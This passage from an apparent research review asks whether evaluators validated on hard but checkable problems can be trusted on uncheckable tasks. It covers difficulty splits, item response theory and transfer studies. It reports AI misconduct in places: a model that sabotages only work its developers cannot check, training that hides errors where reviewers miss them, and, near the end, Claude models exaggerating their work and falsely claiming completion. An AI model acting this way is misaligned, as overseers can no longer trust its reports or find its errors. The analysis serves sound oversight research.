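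Similar results don't show that the causes are similar. Pigs, rats and humans can all break down phenol, a toxic compound, but by different chemical reactions. LaFollette and Shanks report that humans process about 80% of it with sulphate and 12% with glucuronic acid, while the figures for rats are 45% and 40%. Pigs use glucuronic acid for about 95%. An evaluator could likewise reach the right verdict on a level 5 problem by following the logic, or by recognising a familiar technique or the style of a careful writer. Only following the logic would help much with an argument that uses unfamiliar techniques.

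Even a long record of success on checkable problems would leave doubt about uncheckable tasks. LaFollette and Shanks imagine that rats and humans react alike to 80% of the chemicals tested in both. This would be a good guide to new chemicals only if the tested ones were representative. If most belonged to a single family of hydrocarbons, researchers might have learned only that rats and humans react alike to that family. Similarly, success on ten difficulty splits made from competition mathematics would be good evidence about an eleventh such split, but much weaker evidence about research in biology.

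### Comparing mechanisms at a few points

Steel argues that researchers can escape the circle by comparing the model and the target at a few well-chosen points. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott recounts Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons that moulds produce. Aflatoxins caused cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice. People exposed to them had higher rates of liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers could not ethically expose people to the poisons to find out whether humans were more like rats or mice.

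Researchers could compare how mice, rats and humans process the poison. In the second stage, mice make it harmless very effectively, whereas rats and humans do not. Researchers also found the same characteristic mutation in living rats and in lab-grown human cells. They concluded that rats were the better model, without having traced the whole process in humans.

Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. Researchers compare the model and the target at the stages where they are most likely to differ in ways that matter. The most useful stage to compare is a late one that every effect on the outcome has to pass through. If the model and the target match there, earlier differences have not stopped the effect.

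*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) argues that the method is much less helpful for predicting something that has never happened in the target. In the aflatoxin case, the exposure and the cancers had both already occurred in humans, and the question was whether one had caused the other. The paper contrasts this with a plan to give out free bed nets treated with insecticide. The nets may have reduced malaria in one region, but people in another might use them for fishing. Researchers can't settle this with statistics from before the nets arrive, but they could still test whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net.

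With uncheckable tasks, researchers can run the evaluator, record its scores and examine its internal states, but they can't check whether its verdicts are right. This is like giving out the nets and watching people hang them up without being able to count the cases of malaria. Researchers might find that the evaluator processes a research argument in the same way as a competition solution, which would suggest that it relies on the same signs of correctness in both. But examining the evaluator alone can't establish whether those signs are reliable in research, because that is a fact about research. Steel's method works best close to the outcome, which here is whether the verdict is right.

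Steel's reply therefore applies only in part. Experts may be able to check one step of a proof that is too long to check as a whole, or one function in an enormous program, much as Khosrowi's researchers could test the insecticide on its own. If the evaluator often misjudges such parts, there is good reason not to trust it with the whole proof or program. But even if it judges them well, it may still miss errors in how they fit together.

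### Training proxies and true tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses this problem in plans to have AI systems do AI safety research. Some of this research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. One option is to train a system on a related task that is easier to supervise. The paper calls this the training proxy, and calls the task the system is meant to perform the true task. In the paper's example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

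They say the case for relying on a training proxy rests on three claims:

- The proxy and the true task are tightly coupled, meaning that performance on the proxy reliably indicates performance on the true task.
- They remain tightly coupled when the system moves from training to deployment.
- Performance on either task also survives that move.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to deployment, because developers have promising ways to deal with it, such as continuing to train the system on data from its actual use. They worry more about the initial coupling, because nobody can measure it without a way to evaluate performance on the true task. In their example, a system could become very good at predicting the results of honesty tests that do not reliably measure honesty.

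A difficulty split doesn't test coupling with the true task, because its hard items are themselves a proxy for that task. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could understand generalization well enough to predict when it will succeed, or find better ways to evaluate the true task, which would let them rely less on the proxy's resemblance to it.

Researchers disagree about how far training on verifiable tasks will transfer. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for the view that reinforcement learning on a widening range of mostly verifiable tasks will generalize to other domains. They reply that models' success at a fuzzy task like writing is weak evidence for this view, because people can judge writing reliably enough to train models on it directly. The skill may therefore not have come from verifiable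 tasks.

Jacob Pfau, one of their co-authors, guessed in an online discussion that a model would most likely need 3 to 10 times as many training examples from a verifiable task to match the effect of training directly on a nearby task that is not verifiable. One of his examples was practising on olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs. By that estimate, it would take 3,000 to 10,000 olympiad problems to match the improvement from 1,000 clarity comparisons. Pfau added that the ratio would not really be constant, and he thought it plausible that a lack of training in the domain itself holds models back on some non-verifiable tasks.

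Researchers could test this guess, because people can say which of two proofs is clearer. If nobody can judge the results of a task, researchers could not tell whether the ratio was 5 or 500, or whether any amount of practice on verifiable problems would be enough.

### The case for difficulty splits

Difficulty splits are easy to run, and they can eliminate bad methods before anyone relies on them. If an evaluator can't judge level 5 competition problems, there seems to be little reason to trust it with research mathematics. This suggests that failure on a split is more informative than success.

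Whether passing a test on hard but checkable problems is good evidence that a method will work on uncheckable tasks depends on how often good and bad methods pass. Suppose half of all candidate methods would work on uncheckable tasks, and that 95% of those methods pass the test, compared with 60% of the rest. A pass then raises the probability that a method works from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

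Cancer tests on rats can be lopsided in the same way. LaFollette and Shanks quote the philosopher Ronald Giere, who defended the tests by pointing out that all of the roughly thirty chemicals known to cause cancer in humans also cause it in rats at high doses. They reply that, in one study, rats also developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that probably don't cause it in humans. If both figures are right, cancer in rats is hardly any evidence that a chemical is dangerous to people, but no cancer in rats is strong evidence that it is safe.

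Nobody knows the corresponding rates for difficulty splits, because nobody has seen which methods work on uncheckable tasks. There is some reason to think most good methods would pass, since an evaluator that can judge research mathematics should usually be able to judge competition problems. But a good method can fail for reasons unrelated to its merits. In the programming experiment by Sun and colleagues, the generator so rarely wrote a correct program for a competition problem that even a perfect evaluator would have scored low. A failure is strong evidence against a method only when researchers can rule out such explanations.

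Another defence is that an evaluator may have learned a general notion of correctness, which would also apply to uncheckable tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose that their evaluators had learned to recognise sound steps. But on a checkable task, the correct verdict is almost always the one the best available checkers would give. An evaluator that has learned to predict the checkers' verdicts will therefore score about as well on any difficulty split as one that recognises correctness. The two differ only where the checkers are unreliable, which is where tasks become uncheckable.

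Manheim illustrates this with chess in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. If researchers in 1970 had asked grandmasters to grade the moves of chess programs, the grades would have roughly matched the programs' strength for decades. By the late 1990s, the moves that grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won games. An evaluator trained to predict the grandmasters' grades would have seemed reliable until then, and would have begun to mark down good moves. This was not a problem for chess, because researchers can compare programs by having them play each other, but most research arguments have no such contest to settle which one is better.

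A more cautious plan is to move from checkable to uncheckable tasks in small steps. People would use an evaluator on tasks slightly beyond those they can check, wait until better tools or later events make these tasks checkable, test the evaluator on them, and repeat. Hase and colleagues found that easy examples helped less as the difficulty gap grew, which gives some support to keeping the steps small. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar plan for AI safety research, in which each generation of AI systems helps to assess the next, in the hope that the gap between generations stays small.

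The plan works best if the new answers come from an independent source, such as a proof checker or an event that settles a prediction. If they come from the evaluator itself, its errors can go unnoticed and accumulate. An evaluator that kept 95% of its accuracy at each step would have only about 60% left after ten. The tasks that become checkable first are also likely to be the most similar to tasks people could already check, so success on them may be weak evidence of success on the rest. And some mistakes must be caught before anyone acts on them. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

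In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research, a researcher writing as Ansh offers another defense of checkable stand-ins. Ansh argues that fields where people can check results are not necessarily easier than fields where they can't. Designing secure cryptography may be just as hard as AI safety research, and people may be better at evaluating it only because they have worked on it for longer. Developers could therefore train AI systems on difficult, checkable work in a field like cryptography and rely on the skill to carry over to a similar field, rather than from easy tasks to hard ones. They could also test the same models they intend to deploy.

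In terms of the independence assumption, this means choosing checkable tasks that match the uncheckable ones in difficulty and in as many other features as possible. Ansh intuitively expects this kind of transfer to be easier to achieve, but finds it more plausible between cryptography and another branch of computer science than between cryptography and population ethics.

Ansh also points out that a model could probably tell the checkable field from the uncheckable one. A model secretly working against its developers could do good work in cryptography, where they would catch its mistakes, and bad work in safety research, where they would not. The independence assumption would then be false even if the two sets of tasks matched on every feature the developers had measured.

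## Whether difficulty is a single scale

To match checkable tasks with uncheckable ones by difficulty, researchers need a measure that applies to both. They use several measures, which often rank the same problems differently.

### What researchers call difficulty

- Contest level is a judgement by people who know the competitions, such as levels 1 to 5 in MATH.
- School grade is the year in which pupils usually learn the material.
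- The number of steps is a count taken from a worked solution.
- The solve rate among people is the share of contestants or pupils who get a problem right.
- The solve rate among models is the same share for AI systems.
- The difficulty of judging is how often people or evaluators reach the wrong verdict on a proposed solution.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of questions whose school grade doesn't match how often language models solve them. One third-grade science question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest tenth of its dataset for language models, and two large open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river is in the easiest tenth.

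The difficulty of solving a problem and the difficulty of judging a solution can differ even more. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes most people some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. Judging can also be the harder task, as when someone spends minutes writing a plausible but faulty proof that takes an expert days to refute. An evaluator judges solutions, but the levels in MATH and most other measures of difficulty describe how hard problems are to solve. A solution to a level 5 problem may therefore be easier to judge than a solution to a level 3 problem.

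### Item response theory

Test designers have a standard way to estimate difficulty from recorded answers, called item response theory, which they use for exams such as the SAT. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each problem a difficulty β, and says that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. When ability is two units below difficulty, the chance is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. When it is two units above, the chance is about 88%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so a unit means the same thing everywhere on the scale. The levels in MATH come with no guarantee that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5.

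A program estimates the abilities and difficulties using only a table of who got which problem right, by finding the values that best explain the table. In the Rasch model, if everyone answers every problem, the order of difficulty is just the order of the solve rates.

The Rasch model assumes that difficulty is a single scale, so if one problem is harder than another for one test-taker, it must be harder for all of them. Suppose that model A solves 80% of geometry problems and 40% of algebra problems, while model B does the reverse. The Rasch model would give A and B the same ability and both subjects the same difficulty, and would predict 60% in all four cases, which is off by 20 points each time.

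Such reversals do occur. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of six datasets with a numerical difficulty for each problem, rates chess puzzles by how human players did on them. Most of the models tested did worse as the puzzles got harder. But on some of the harder puzzles, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus went against this trend and outperformed GPT-4 Turbo, which had done better on the simple ones.

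More elaborate versions of the theory allow for guessing, or for some problems separating strong and weak test-takers more sharply than others. With guessing among four answer options, someone two units below a problem's difficulty has about a 34% chance of getting it right instead of 12%. But when Kordi and colleagues tried a version with four parameters per problem, it placed problems that no model had solved near the middle of the difficulty scale. They chose the Rasch model partly to avoid such results.

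Item response theory can't place an uncheckable task on the scale, because it needs answers already marked right or wrong. Even for a checkable problem that no model has solved, the data show only that it is harder than the rest. Researchers can still measure features of an uncheckable task, such as its length or how hard it looks to an expert. These would be useful if they tracked how hard the task is for models.

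### How well human measures match

Kordi and colleagues compared human measures of difficulty with model difficulty, using answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each of six datasets, which covered school science, mathematics, academic knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. The team estimated a Rasch difficulty for each problem, ranked the problems by it, and compared that order with the order from each human measure. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

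The highest correlation with difficulty was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but −0.08 in MATH. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, longer answers went with slightly easier questions (−0.28). According to a caption in the paper's appendix, however, answer length correlates negatively throughout, so the 0.56 needs some caution.

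The MATH figures also come only from level 5 problems, because the leaderboard uses no others. If the number of steps mainly separates level 1 problems from level 5 problems, a comparison within level 5 would miss most of the relationship between steps and difficulty. The −0.08 therefore doesn't show that the number of steps is irrelevant across all of MATH.

Ding and colleagues report closer agreement between people and models. They showed people pairs of problems, asked which was harder, and compared the majority view of five people with difficulties estimated from models' answers. People and models agreed on 94% of pairs in GSM8K, 74% in ARC (the school science dataset) and 73% in Winogrande (a test of common sense). Guessing would give 50%. Many participants said the ARC and Winogrande pairs were hard to rank. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding's team had also selected the models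 whose rankings best matched human judgements, which would account for some of this agreement.

Human measures therefore seem to work best for problems like those in GSM8K, where difficulty depends largely on how much arithmetic they require. They are a poor guide to how hard an unfamiliar kind of task will be for a model.

### Training on one tenth at a time

Kordi and colleagues also tested how far training carries over from one difficulty to another. They sorted each dataset by Rasch difficulty, split it into ten equal bins, and fine-tuned seven models (1 billion to 14 billion parameters) on one bin at a time. They then compared each model's accuracy after training with its accuracy before.

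The gains were mostly in bins near the training bin. When the team trained the largest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, it improved on neighbouring bins but did much worse from about the middle of the scale upward. Far from the training bin, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. Models trained on the hardest bins of BBH, a set of reasoning problems chosen because language models found them difficult, also got worse at easy questions. On ARC, accuracy barely changed in any bin. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved across a moderate range of difficulties, while the Llama models mostly did not.

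These results fit Hase and colleagues' finding that easy examples help less as the difficulty gap grows. They also suggest that the size of the gap matters more than an experiment with two or three tiers can show. The hardest item in an "easy" tier may be almost as hard as the easiest item in a "hard" one, so some of the apparent transfer could be between items of similar difficulty.

The experiment is of limited use for oversight because Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned generators, not reward models. Their results therefore do not test Sun and colleagues' claim that evaluators generalize better than generators. A direct test would train evaluators on one difficulty bin at a time and rank the test solutions by how hard they are to judge. The Rasch formula could produce that ranking too, with evaluators in place of solvers and correct verdicts in place of correct answers.

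The bins were also small, with about 132 problems in each tenth of MATH. All of these problems came from level 5, so even the "easiest" bin contained problems that other researchers treat as hard. Bins that differ in difficulty may also differ in content. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that a difference in content alone can have a similar effect. They trained a 7B model by reinforcement learning on 2,000 mathematics problems with similar wording and subject matter. Its accuracy rose by 7.25 points on the problems most similar to the training set but fell by 2.5 points on the least similar.

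### Studies with other patterns

Ding and colleagues ran an earlier version of the same experiment. They divided training problems into seven bins by difficulty and compared a model trained on each bin with one trained on a random mixture. Relative to the mixture, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when training and test problems were similarly difficult. On contest mathematics and GSM8K, training on the harder bins generalized much worse than training on the mixture. For small models trained on chess puzzles, the benefit extended over a wider range of difficulties. These results mostly agree with those of Kordi and colleagues.

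Chen and colleagues instead report that training on hard problems carries over to easy ones, but not vice versa. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, to train separate models on five difficulty levels of MATH problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assigned these levels in place of the dataset's own, using a written description of the reasoning each level requires, from applying a basic rule to reasoning from first principles.

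The paper's evidence is that the 7b model trained on level 5 problems got 94.5% of level 1 problems right, while the one trained on level 1 got only 52.0% of level 5 problems right. But before either training run, the model scored 95.5% on level 1 and 52.0% on level 5. The gap shows that level 5 problems are harder, not that training carries over better from hard problems to easy ones than the reverse.

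The next table shows how much training changed each model's accuracy on level 5 problems, in percentage points. The first two results columns use problems from the training pool, which only the models trained on level 5 had seen. The last two use a separate test set.

| Trained on | 7b, training pool | 3b, training pool | 7b, test set | 3b, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | +10 |
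| Level 2 | +2 | −1 | −2.5 | +12.5 |
| Level 3 | +4.5 | −3.5 | 0 | +22.5 |
| Level 4 | +5 | −0.5 | +5 | +25 |
| Level 5 | +12 | +3 | +2.5 | +25 |

The first column of results shows a steady decline with distance, and the last shows a substantial gain even from level 1 problems. The other two columns show little pattern. The test scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 problems per level, so one problem can move a score by 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues also kept the version of each model that scored best on that same test set, which would inflate the scores. Their data are compatible with some effect of the difficulty gap but too noisy to establish its size.

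*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that the difficulty of the training problems had almost no effect in on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own solutions, and a teacher model rates each word, or part of a word, by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Training makes the student more likely to write what the teacher rates highly, and requires no answer key.

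The team made three training sets of 25,000 problems each. The teacher had solved every problem in the first set on all four attempts and none in the second, and the third was a random selection. Students trained on the three sets averaged nearly the same accuracy on six mathematics tests. In a more extreme comparison, the team trained students on either the grade-school problems of GSM8K or the hardest part of DeepMath-103K, a set of advanced problems. Their final averages were less than two points apart, though both generally scored lower than students trained on a more varied set.

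### Why the results may differ

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the models learned. Kordi's and Ding's teams used supervised fine-tuning, while in the other two studies models learned from feedback on their own attempts. Imitating fixed answers can lower performance even without a difficulty gap. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a 7B model's score on MATH fell from 68.8% to 23.6% after it imitated the training set's questions and answers, and to 42.0% after it imitated worked solutions from a stronger model. When the model was trained with reinforcement learning instead, its score rose from 68.8% to 74.0%.

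Kordi and colleagues had the same problem with MATH and avoided it by training on correct solutions the models themselves had written. Imitation may still cause some of the losses on the other datasets, but it would not by itself explain why accuracy fell more as the difficulty gap grew.

Reinforcement learning may be less sensitive to difficulty because it mostly makes a model better at using what it has already learned. Chen and colleagues found that training on a tenth of the MATH training problems gave 73.6% accuracy, almost as much as training on all of them. Even training on the test problems gave only 74.0%.

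Distillation instead has the advantage that a stronger model, the teacher, gives the student feedback on every word. Li and colleagues conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning rather than the answers to particular problems. If so, the student can learn it equally well from easy or hard problems. The teacher's feedback was useful even on problems it had failed to solve, which is encouraging for oversight. But the teachers already had the skills that the final tests measured, and no such teacher exists for a task beyond every available model.

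The studies also judge their models against different baselines. Suppose a model scores 60% on hard questions before training and 58% after training on either easy or hard examples. Kordi and colleagues would record a loss of two points. Hase and colleagues would divide the change from training on easy examples by the change from training on hard ones, so their measure, the supervision gap recovered, would be (58 − 60)/(58 − 60), or 100%. Both results are correct, but only the first shows that training lowered the score.

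The effect of the difficulty gap therefore seems to depend on the training method, and may differ between evaluators and generators. To rely on an evaluator for uncheckable tasks, a developer would need to know how large the gap is and how it affects the developer's own training method. The size of the gap is particularly hard to find out, since nobody can place those tasks on the difficulty scale.

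### Beyond the last level

Even if researchers could number the levels beyond 5, the results on levels 1 to 5 would not determine what happens there. Suppose an evaluator picks a correct solution on 91%, 91%, 89%, 87% and 85% of problems at the five levels. These numbers are invented. The best-fitting straight line for level x is

accuracy = 93.4 − 1.6x

A threshold curve, which stays nearly flat and then drops, also fits:

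accuracy = 92 / (1 + e^(0.6(x − 9)))

| Level | Invented result | Straight line | Threshold curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| 2 | 91% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 89% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 87% | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 85% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| 8 | none | 80.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | none | 77.4% | 32.6% |

The line and the curve are both within one point of every result. With 250 problems per level, each result would have a standard error of about two points, which is too large to distinguish between them. But at level 10, the line predicts that the evaluator succeeds on about three-quarters of problems, while the curve predicts about a third.

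A larger test would help a little. With about 4,000 problems per level, the standard error would be half a point, and a researcher might begin to see the bend in the curve. But another curve that bends later could still fit the results. Choosing between the curves requires a reason to expect a smooth decline or a sudden one, such as knowledge of how the evaluator reaches its verdicts.

### Hard for which model

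In the Rasch model, the chance of solving a problem depends on the difference between the solver's ability and the problem's difficulty, so a problem that is hard for one solver can be easy for another. Li and colleagues report recent scores for two small models after distillation. AMC and AIME are the school competitions described earlier. BeyondAIME and OlymMATH-Hard contain harder problems, and those in OlymMATH-Hard are at olympiad level. The last column shows the difference in ability that the Rasch formula implies for each pair of scores.

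| Test | 1.5b model | 7b model | Implied difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.5% | 95.0% | 0.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 80.4% | 91.7% | 1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.2% | 42.8% | 0.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 30.1% | 49.7% | 0.8 |
| BeyondAIME | 13.6% | 26.5% | 0.8 |
| OlymMATH-Hard | 4.7% | 8.7% | 0.7 |

If difficulty were a single scale, the implied difference between the two models would be about the same on every test, and it roughly is. This check is rough because each test mixes easier and harder problems, and the two models come from the same family. But it suggests that a single scale can be a fair approximation for similar models on competition mathematics, even though it fails for chess puzzles and across school subjects.

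The scores also show that the hard problems in MATH, levels 4 and 5, have become much easier for 7b models. The 7b model in the table got about 25 of the 500 MATH500 problems wrong. Even if all 25 were hard problems, it would have solved 237 of the 262 at those levels, or 90%. The 7b generator that Sun and colleagues trained on easy PRM800K problems in 2024 solved 32 of the same 262, or 12%. In Rasch terms, these problems were two units above the ability of a 7b model in 2024 and are now at least two units below it, although some of the change may come from models having seen the problems before.

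Leading systems are much stronger than a 7B model, so levels 4 and 5 cannot be hard for them either. Small models got the low scores on OlymMATH-Hard, so those scores do not show that olympiad problems are still hard for leading systems.

The older results are still evidence that an evaluator trained on easy problems could help weak generators with problems that were hard for them. But repeating the same split with a current model would mostly compare one set of easy problems with another. An evaluator could also help only a little. If 95% of a generator's solutions are correct, choosing among them with a perfect evaluator beats choosing at random by at most five percentage points.

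The errors an evaluator has to catch have probably changed too. The 2024 generators made mistakes like mixing up units in the problem about the robot in the hallway. A model that solves nearly all the problems makes fewer mistakes, but the rest may be harder to notice. The 2024 evaluators might do better or worse on a stronger model's solutions to the same questions.

Researchers can replace a saturated tier with harder problems and define the split by what a particular model can solve. The new problems are again difficult for the generator, but they still need known answers. This approach also leaves out the people or programs that check the work, whose abilities do not improve just because the generator's do.

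## What makes a task uncheckable

A problem whose answer is hidden from the model differs from the uncheckable task it stands in for, because people know the problem's answer. How much this difference matters depends on why people can't check the task, and there are several possible reasons.

### The answer key

A program can instantly compare a model's answer of 3/56 with the stored answer to the polynomial problem described earlier. Someone without the stored answer could use a rule that holds for every polynomial of degree 5:

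p(8) = 6p(7) − 15p(6) + 20p(5) − 15p(4) + 6p(3) − p(2)

Substituting the six values from the problem gives 3/56, so the answer is right. But anyone who knows this rule can use it to solve the problem, so checking the answer takes as much skill and effort as finding it. The level 5 problem about inserting parentheses into 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 + 1 is similar. To confirm that there are four possible values, a checker has to find them (121, 122, 126 and 144) and make sure there are no others.

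The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, uses competition mathematics to show how preparation can make a task easier to check. Once someone has solved a problem and written down the answer, anyone with the answer key can check a proposed answer at a glance. Similarly, reading a program to see whether it works is tedious, but a good set of tests for a programming problem can check any number of programs quickly.

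A MATH problem is easy to check partly because the test comes with an answer key, and the key exists because people can solve the problem. A question that no expert could answer, or whose answer experts disputed, would be useless in a contest. When researchers hide the key in a difficulty split, they withhold the labels from the model, but people have still solved the problem.

Some problems that nobody has solved are still easy to check without an answer key. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, works on problems like this by generating and testing many candidates. Nobody has to know the best arrangement to measure a new one and see whether it beats the record, although beating the record doesn't prove that a better arrangement is impossible.

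### Reasons people can't check a task

The table lists seven reasons a task can be uncheckable and what, if anything, a level 5 MATH problem shares with each kind of task. Several reasons can apply to the same task.

| Reason | Example | What a level 5 problem shares |
|---|---|---|
| Checking costs too much | Every factual claim in thousands of essays | Without the key, checking takes skilled work |
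| The result comes too late | Whether a diet improves health over many years | Nothing |
| Finding out is dangerous | Whether an AI system would do serious harm if it could | Nothing |
| The available checkers lack expertise | A specialised physics answer, with no physicist to ask | Many people could not check it, but others can |
| There is no agreed criterion | Which of two research directions is more promising | Nothing |
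| People make the same mistake | A false theory that a whole field accepts | Some problems have a tempting wrong answer |
| No one can follow the argument | A proof of safety that uses concepts humans lack | Nothing, since people wrote the solution |

A hard MATH problem is most like a task that few people have the time or expertise to check. The student who got 8 of the 20 MATH problems right would probably have struggled to judge solutions to the other 12, while the olympiad gold medallist could have judged nearly all of them. Without the answer key, that student is in roughly the same position with a level 5 problem as a layperson with a specialised physics question. We can therefore learn something from a difficulty split about tasks that are uncheckable only because the people able to check them are too few or too busy.

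How long an answer takes to check has little to do with how hard the task is. Wei points out that anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people. Such a task is uncheckable only until the evidence is available.

Danger can rule out a check that would otherwise be simple. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that safety research may be harder to automate than capabilities research because it may lack tasks that give feedback on outcomes reasonably safely. Developers could learn whether a system would cause serious harm by giving it the opportunity, but they can't responsibly run that test. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals.

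### Fuzzy tasks and shared mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an output meets them. A fuzzy task, such as discussing what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

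*Benchmarking Real Work*, an online post about measuring AI capabilities, describes two ways a task can be fuzzy. Either the goal is unclear, or the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached it. "Find a promising research direction" is fuzzy in the first way, and "find out whether this model is honest" is fuzzy mostly in the second. Even a very hard contest problem is fuzzy in neither way, because it states exactly what to find and has one right answer.

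Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Rules for recognising a bus in a picture are hard to write down, but people recognise buses reliably, so their verdicts make good training labels. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement of the outputs is systematically flawed. They give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely accepted without good evidence that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether.

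Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If 15 reviewers each judge 70% of claims correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and it is always wrong on the claims that mislead them.

Hard MATH problems can mislead people in the same way. In the polynomial problem, many solvers might assume that the formula still holds at 8 and answer 8/63, but the answer key or a more careful solver would show them the mistake. Physicists had no answer key for the aether, and they gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well where they are not, as in psychology.

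Future safety research may also contain arguments that no person can follow. According to Bowkis and colleagues, these arguments might use concepts with no human equivalent, or rules of thumb that an AI system has learned from patterns in vast amounts of data. A human reviewer couldn't check these directly even with more money or time. Level 5 problems in MATH are a poor model of such arguments, because every problem in MATH comes with a solution that people can understand.

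### When every part is right and the whole is wrong

A solution to a contest problem is correct if every step is correct and the steps reach the answer. The process reward models described earlier rely on this structure when they multiply the step scores. Some research conclusions lack it. Bowkis and colleagues discuss one example, an overall safety assessment that combines many studies into an estimate of how likely a new AI system is to be secretly working against its developers.

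Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that the system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all depend on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is one in five. Each paper may include an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty, but someone who treats the ten as independent will be far too confident that the system is safe.

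An evaluator trained to find faulty steps could approve all ten papers and miss this error, because the mistake is in how the papers are combined. Training on harder MATH problems wouldn't necessarily help. A longer solution gives an evaluator more steps to check, but little practice in judging how much two uncertain studies rely on the same assumptions.

### What models learn from tasks people can check

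Checkability also affects how developers train models. If a program can check a model's answers, developers can reward the correct ones, however hard the problem is. Otherwise, they can reward answers that people or other models approve of, or leave the task out of training and hope that skills from other tasks carry over.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which says that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

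- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, and not only sort them into right and wrong.

Final answers in MATH have all of these properties except the ranking. According to Wei, the same is true of almost every popular AI benchmark of the past decade, since a benchmark without them would be unlikely to become popular. So hard but checkable stand-ins will usually also be very good training material. The AI researcher Karpathy observes that AI systems have progressed quickly on verifiable tasks, while ability on other tasks has to come from generalization or from weaker methods such as imitation.

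Training with an answer key and training on reviewers' judgments can leave different errors. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. An answer key penalises any wrong result, so assume that training with one removes half of each kind, leaving 40 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Now assume instead that reviewers supply the rewards, that they notice 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and that training removes only the errors they notice. That leaves 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones.

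The second model makes fewer errors, 26 instead of 50. But if the same reviewers check its work again, they will catch only about 9 of the 26 (35%), compared with 37 of the 50 (74%) made by the model trained with the key. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to optimisation pressure, meaning that training for approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI systems may make errors that people do not expect. For example, an AI system doing research might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

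An evaluator's record on level 5 problems may therefore overstate how well it would do on uncheckable work, even if that work is equally difficult. The independence assumption from earlier would fail because of how the generator learned. A difficulty split that uses a current generator can hide this failure, since the generator has probably already received rewards for right answers to similar problems. Sun and colleagues came closer to the uncheckable case in the runs that used only the evaluator's scores as rewards on hard problems, and the results were mixed.

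### How models behave where checking is hard

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that in his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models often exaggerated what they had done, failed to mention problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard for a program to check. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published study and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. If he then asked whether it had completed the instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not.

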